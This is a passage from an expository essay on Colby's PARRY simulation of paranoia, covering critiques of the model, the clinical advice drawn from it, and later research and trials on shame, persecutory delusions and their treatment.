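Critics had also called the model ad hoc, meaning that Colby had designed it after the fact to fit a few special cases. He agreed that it was "circumscribed" and that it explained the data it was built to explain, which he regarded as the least a model should do. He claimed some generality for the language program, since other systems could use it to interpret typed English. Kochen (1981) took up the same issue in *On the generality of PARRY, Colby's paranoia model*. The issue is serious for the tests because every psychiatrist who questioned the program met a version of one invented man with one delusion about gangsters. The 1971 program also began each interview in the same state, so repeated interviews could show how it responded to different doctors but not whether the theory fitted different patients. Modelling a jealous husband, or a woman convinced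 that her neighbours were poisoning her, would have required new beliefs and replies, and perhaps new rules.

The debate continued for two more years. Manschreck's commentary, *Modeling a paranoid mind: A narrower interpretation of the results*, appeared in 1983, and Colby (1983) responded to the discussion in *Limits on the scope of PARRY as a model for paranoia*. A narrow interpretation is safer because the psychiatrists in these experiments saw only what an interviewee typed during a single conversation, whereas paranoia can last for years and affect a patient's marriage, work and dealings with neighbours.

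### Whether a program can feel shame

One remaining philosophical objection is that a computer cannot be ashamed of anything. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to give a machine a mind, and Colby and three of the commentators cited him. Others were more open to the idea of emotion in machines. Carbonell (1981), in *Issues in computer modeling of cognitive phenomena*, cited Aaron Sloman's paper *Why robots will have emotions*.

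Colby did not need to settle the matter. He had written in 1974 that PARRY was an imitation, a "mind-like artifact" and "not the real thing", and that it did not copy a whole person. On this view, the shame variable represents shame the way a number in a weather model represents rainfall. It only needs to rise and fall under the right conditions and have the right effects on the rest of the system.

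This reply is enough to justify building the model, but it leaves out an important part of Colby's theory, that a patient shifts blame to avoid the pain of humiliation. In the program, high shame leads to blame because a programmer wrote a rule connecting the two. Running the program can show what follows if people have this motive, but only studies of people can show that they do.

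## The advice to clinicians and how it stands today

Colby wanted the theory to help people who treat paranoid patients. In 1976 he published a four-page paper in *Archives of General Psychiatry*, *Clinical Implications of a Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, in which he claimed that the theory had consequences for understanding, treating, managing and preventing paranoid disorders. He also argued that a theory with many true consequences is more acceptable than its rivals.

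That argument holds only if someone checks that the consequences are true and rival theories don't share them. Advice to avoid humiliating a suspicious patient follows from Colby's theory, but it also follows from the view that the patient is mainly frightened, and from ordinary courtesy, so its success would do little to favour shame over fear. Colby's earlier prediction, that people who become less sensitive to humiliation will rely less on paranoid strategies, is more useful because a theory based on disturbed perception gives no particular reason to expect it.

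Of the four purposes, the theory is most useful for management, because it describes what happens between two people during a conversation. It is least useful for prevention, because it begins with an adult who already deflects blame and so offers parents and teachers no guidance on how to keep a child from becoming such an adult.

### From the simulation to cognitive therapy

Three years later, in *Cognitive therapy of paranoid conditions*, Colby, Faught and Parkison (1979) connected the model with cognitive therapy, then a new treatment, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck had developed for depression. The therapist helps the patient notice the thoughts that accompany a painful feeling, treat them as hypotheses, and compare them with the evidence. A depressed man who thinks "I fail at everything" might list what he did that week, or try a task he expects to fail.

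The method suits Colby's model because both link what a person believes to what he feels and does. The model also suggests that a therapist could address either the persecutory belief, for example that the doctor is malevolent, or the patient's earlier belief that he is defective. If Colby was right, the persecutory belief protects the patient from shame, so a therapist who removes it without dealing with the shame leaves him with a reason to blame someone else. A therapist could test this inference from the theory by comparing treatments aimed at each belief.

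Faught and colleagues noted in 1974 that a patient who wants a psychiatrist's help sometimes has to examine his own behaviour and weigh the psychiatrist's opinion of it. In Colby's theory, weighing an unfavourable opinion of himself sets off a paranoid patient's warning of humiliation. Cognitive therapy therefore asks him to do what he finds hardest, and its gentle, collaborative style may matter more for him than for a depressed patient, who often accepts blame too readily.

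Both clinical papers derived their advice from the simulation, and neither tested a treatment on patients. The 1979 paper's subtitle describes its contents as "heuristic suggestions based on a computer simulation model". The treatment study it cites, by Rush, Khatami and Beck, concerned chronic depression.

Therapists later adapted cognitive therapy for delusions. *Cognitive therapy for delusions in schizophrenia* attributes this partly to the idea that delusions lie on a continuum with other illogical thinking. If delusions arise from distortions of normal thought, as depression and anxiety are assumed to, methods developed for those disorders may also help with delusions. Faught had adopted a similar idea when he made the program's paranoia emerge from ordinary rules, but this does not show that therapists took the idea from him or from Colby. Beck had published a case of psychotherapy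 with a deluded patient in 1952, almost twenty years before PARRY.

### What the program's rules imply for an interviewer

The 1974 rules are detailed enough to yield practical advice about interviewing. The advice below is drawn from those rules and is not Colby's own.

A psychiatrist who works through a standard list of questions may shame the patient without saying anything unkind, since the program treats questions about friends, schooling and income as hints of a defect. Questions that seem to check the patient's competence or honesty may have the same effect. Faught and colleagues list two further beliefs that count as evidence against the self: that the interviewer thinks the patient does not understand the questions, and that the interviewer thinks the patient cheated someone. Repeating a question slowly could suggest the first, and asking whether the bookmaker really owed him money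 could suggest the second. A clinician still needs the answers, so the practical advice would be to explain the reason for the questions and spread out the sensitive ones.

The program also responds to how the interviewer runs the conversation. It measures how far each party dominates, using evidence such as the number of new topics the interviewer introduces. It also compares the interviewer's behaviour with its model of how interviewers normally behave, and treats unpredictability as potentially threatening. A doctor who jumps from religion to work to sex may therefore alarm the patient even if each question is harmless. A doctor who follows up what the patient has just said, and announces a change of subject, gives him less to be suspicious of.

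Strong emotion can also reduce the amount of evidence the program needs to reach certain conclusions. This suggests that the worst time to argue with a patient about his suspicions is when he is most upset. Even if the doctor's arguments are sound, the patient will need less evidence than usual to conclude that the doctor is against him.

Once the paranoid mode has begun, the doctor should apologise, not counter-attack, because the damage might otherwise quickly become permanent. Suppose that the threshold for the mode is 8 (an invented figure) and that shame has reached 9. An apology only has to lower shame by a little more than 1 to end the mode. If the doctor instead insults the patient three times, with an increment of 0.3 each time, shame rises to 12.3, then 14.6, then 16.2. When the program raises the minimum for shame to half its peak, or 8.1, shame can no longer fall below the threshold,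 so no later apology can end the mode. This calculation leaves out decay, the relief the patient gets from hitting back, and the larger increments that apply when shame is high.

The advice to apologise conflicts with Colby's view that paranoid patients do not accept apologies. Both could be right if patients reject an apology aloud but are still calmed by it, or if an apology works only before a patient becomes firmly suspicious. The model's rules cannot be used to decide which is true, because the programmers wrote the calming effect into them.

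The rising minimum implies that humiliating a patient early in an interview does more harm than doing so at the end, because the effect lasts for the rest of the interview. All three minimums return to 0 when the next interview starts, although a real patient might remember the humiliation for years.

### Rival explanations

Colby compared his theory with its competitors in a 1977 article in the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, *Appraisal of Four Psychological Theories of Paranoid Phenomena*. Such comparisons are difficult because most theories of paranoia explain the same few striking facts. Freud's, Colby's and Maher's theories can all account for a man's belief that the Mafia is after him, but Freud's traces it to a forbidden wish, Colby's to a threat of humiliation, and Maher's to a strange experience that needed explaining.

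The later theory closest to Colby's came from the British psychologist Richard Bentall and his co-workers. They proposed that people with persecutory delusions blame others for bad events to keep negative beliefs about themselves out of awareness. In 1994 Lyon, Kaney and Bentall tested this with two measures of how people explain events, one open and one disguised as a memory test. When asked openly, patients with persecutory delusions tended to blame bad outcomes on something outside themselves, but on the disguised test they answered more like depressed patients, who blamed themselves.

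This is much closer to Colby's central claim than anything he could cite in the 1970s, because it suggests self-blame beneath the blame of others. Later attempts to find the same contrast gave mixed results. A 2018 meta-analysis in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, by Philip Murphy, Bentall and colleagues, found support for the tendency to blame others but less consistent support for hidden low self-esteem. Bentall's theory agrees with Colby's on the main point, but this is weak evidence that Colby influenced him, since the idea that delusions defend the self goes back at least to Freud.

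The Oxford psychologist Daniel Freeman has developed a different account, which treats a persecutory delusion as a mistaken belief about danger. Negative beliefs about the self contribute directly, because a person who feels weak or inferior also feels like an easy target. Worry, poor sleep and odd perceptual experiences add to the sense of threat. The person then avoids other people or takes precautions, and so never discovers that he was safe.

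The two accounts seem to differ on what happens to a patient's self-esteem. If blaming others protects him, his self-esteem should recover once he does it, but if paranoia grows directly out of feeling vulnerable, it should stay low. In a 2011 study, Viviane Thewissen and colleagues prompted people to report their feelings repeatedly during daily life. Self-esteem fell and anxiety rose before episodes of paranoia, and self-esteem was low during them.

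That result counts against the idea that the defence works well, but less against Colby's theory, because he thought the strategy backfired. On his account, a patient who keeps using it could have chronically high shame. This makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers could take high self-esteem as a sign that the defence had succeeded and low self-esteem as a sign that it had failed. To distinguish the theories, they would need to measure shame immediately before and after a person blames somebody, and show that the blaming brought relief.

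### Later evidence on shame

Studies since Colby's time have found that people who feel more shame also tend to be more paranoid. In 2014 Judith Johnson and colleagues gave questionnaires on stressful events, shame and paranoia to 60 young adults using mental health services. Stressful events were associated with paranoia among those who scored high on shame, but not reliably among those who scored low. This fits the idea that shame makes people react to trouble with suspicion.

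But the participants answered all the questionnaires at one time, so the result does not show whether shame led to paranoia or paranoia led to shame. A person may be ashamed of having accused his friends or of needing psychiatric care. Bullying or abuse could also produce both. Even if shame came first, the result would not show that the participants became suspicious to avoid it.

An experiment can test the direction of cause and effect. In 2014, Freeman and colleagues had 60 women who were prone to mistrustful thoughts take a virtual-reality ride on an underground train twice, once at their normal height and once with their viewpoint lowered. The other passengers were programmed to behave neutrally. With the lowered viewpoint, the women compared themselves less favourably with others and had more paranoid thoughts about the passengers. The change in how they compared themselves accounted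 for the increase in paranoia.

The experiment is good evidence that feeling inferior can cause mild, temporary suspicion, but the women in it did not have persecutory delusions. The result fits Colby's theory, in which paranoia begins with a sense of defect, but it fits Freeman's equally well, because a shorter person may feel less able to defend herself.

### Treating persecutory delusions today

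Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis extended Beck's approach, and early trials found modest benefits for delusions. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Stephanie Mehl, Dirk Werner and Tania Lincoln found that the therapy reduced delusions by 0.27 of a standard deviation more than usual care by the end of treatment, but they found no clear advantage over other psychological treatments.

Freeman's group then designed treatments to target particular causes, so the trials also tested whether those causes were real. In a 2015 trial with 150 patients, half received six sessions on reducing worry in addition to their usual care. Their worry and persecutory delusions both fell by about half a standard deviation compared with usual care alone, and the change in worry accounted for roughly two thirds of the change in delusions. The therapists did not argue with the patients about whether anyone was persecuting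 them.

Testing Colby's theory would require a trial like this that targets shame. The nearest equivalent is a small trial that Freeman's group published in 2014. The researchers assigned 30 patients with persecutory delusions to usual care, either alone or with six sessions aimed at negative beliefs about the self. Patients who had the sessions reported better well-being and self-esteem. Their paranoia also decreased somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few patients, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect, so it neither confirms Colby's prediction nor counts much against it.

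Other treatments are based on relearning safety. The patient enters a situation he fears, gives up his usual precautions, and finds out what happens. In a 2016 experiment, Freeman and colleagues had 30 patients with persecutory delusions spend a session in virtual trains and lifts. One group tried to give up their precautions, for instance by looking at the other passengers and approaching them. The other group simply stayed in the same situations. Conviction in the delusion fell by 22 percentage points more in the first group.

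PARRY's rules create a similar trap, because attacking the interviewer or withdrawing relieves the simulated patient's negative affects without revealing whether the interviewer meant well. For Colby the relief is mainly from shame, while for Freeman it is from fear. A treatment that persuades patients to drop their defences could work on either account, so its success does not show which is right.

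The largest benefits so far came from the Feeling Safe programme, which combines these methods. Patients choose from modules on worry, sleep, self-confidence, voices and feeling safe around other people. In a 2021 *Lancet Psychiatry* trial, Freeman and colleagues studied 130 patients whose delusions had persisted despite treatment. They randomly assigned each patient to the programme or to befriending, in which a therapist offered friendly conversation for a similar amount of time. After six months, conviction in the delusion was about 11 percentage points lower in the Feeling Safe group than in the befriending group (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points).

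Befriending is a demanding comparison. It gives patients a sympathetic person who does not challenge or criticise them, which is much of what the rules in Colby's program recommend. The trial suggests that patients gain more if therapists also help them learn that they are safe. It cannot show how much the self-confidence module contributed, because patients received it alongside other modules.

Therapists are still working out how to deal with shame. *Shame in the Psychotherapy for Psychosis* (2026) is a notice from Austen Riggs, a psychiatric hospital, about an article by Jeremy Ridenour, Jay Hamm and colleagues. According to its summary, shame can trigger and worsen psychotic symptoms and lead to poorer treatment outcomes, and it may result in withdrawal or paranoia. Yet "little has been written" about how therapists can be sensitive to it. Colby had addressed the same problem fifty years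 earlier, so this gap suggests that his clinical papers did not start a lasting tradition of treatment, though many clinicians would now agree with him that shame matters.
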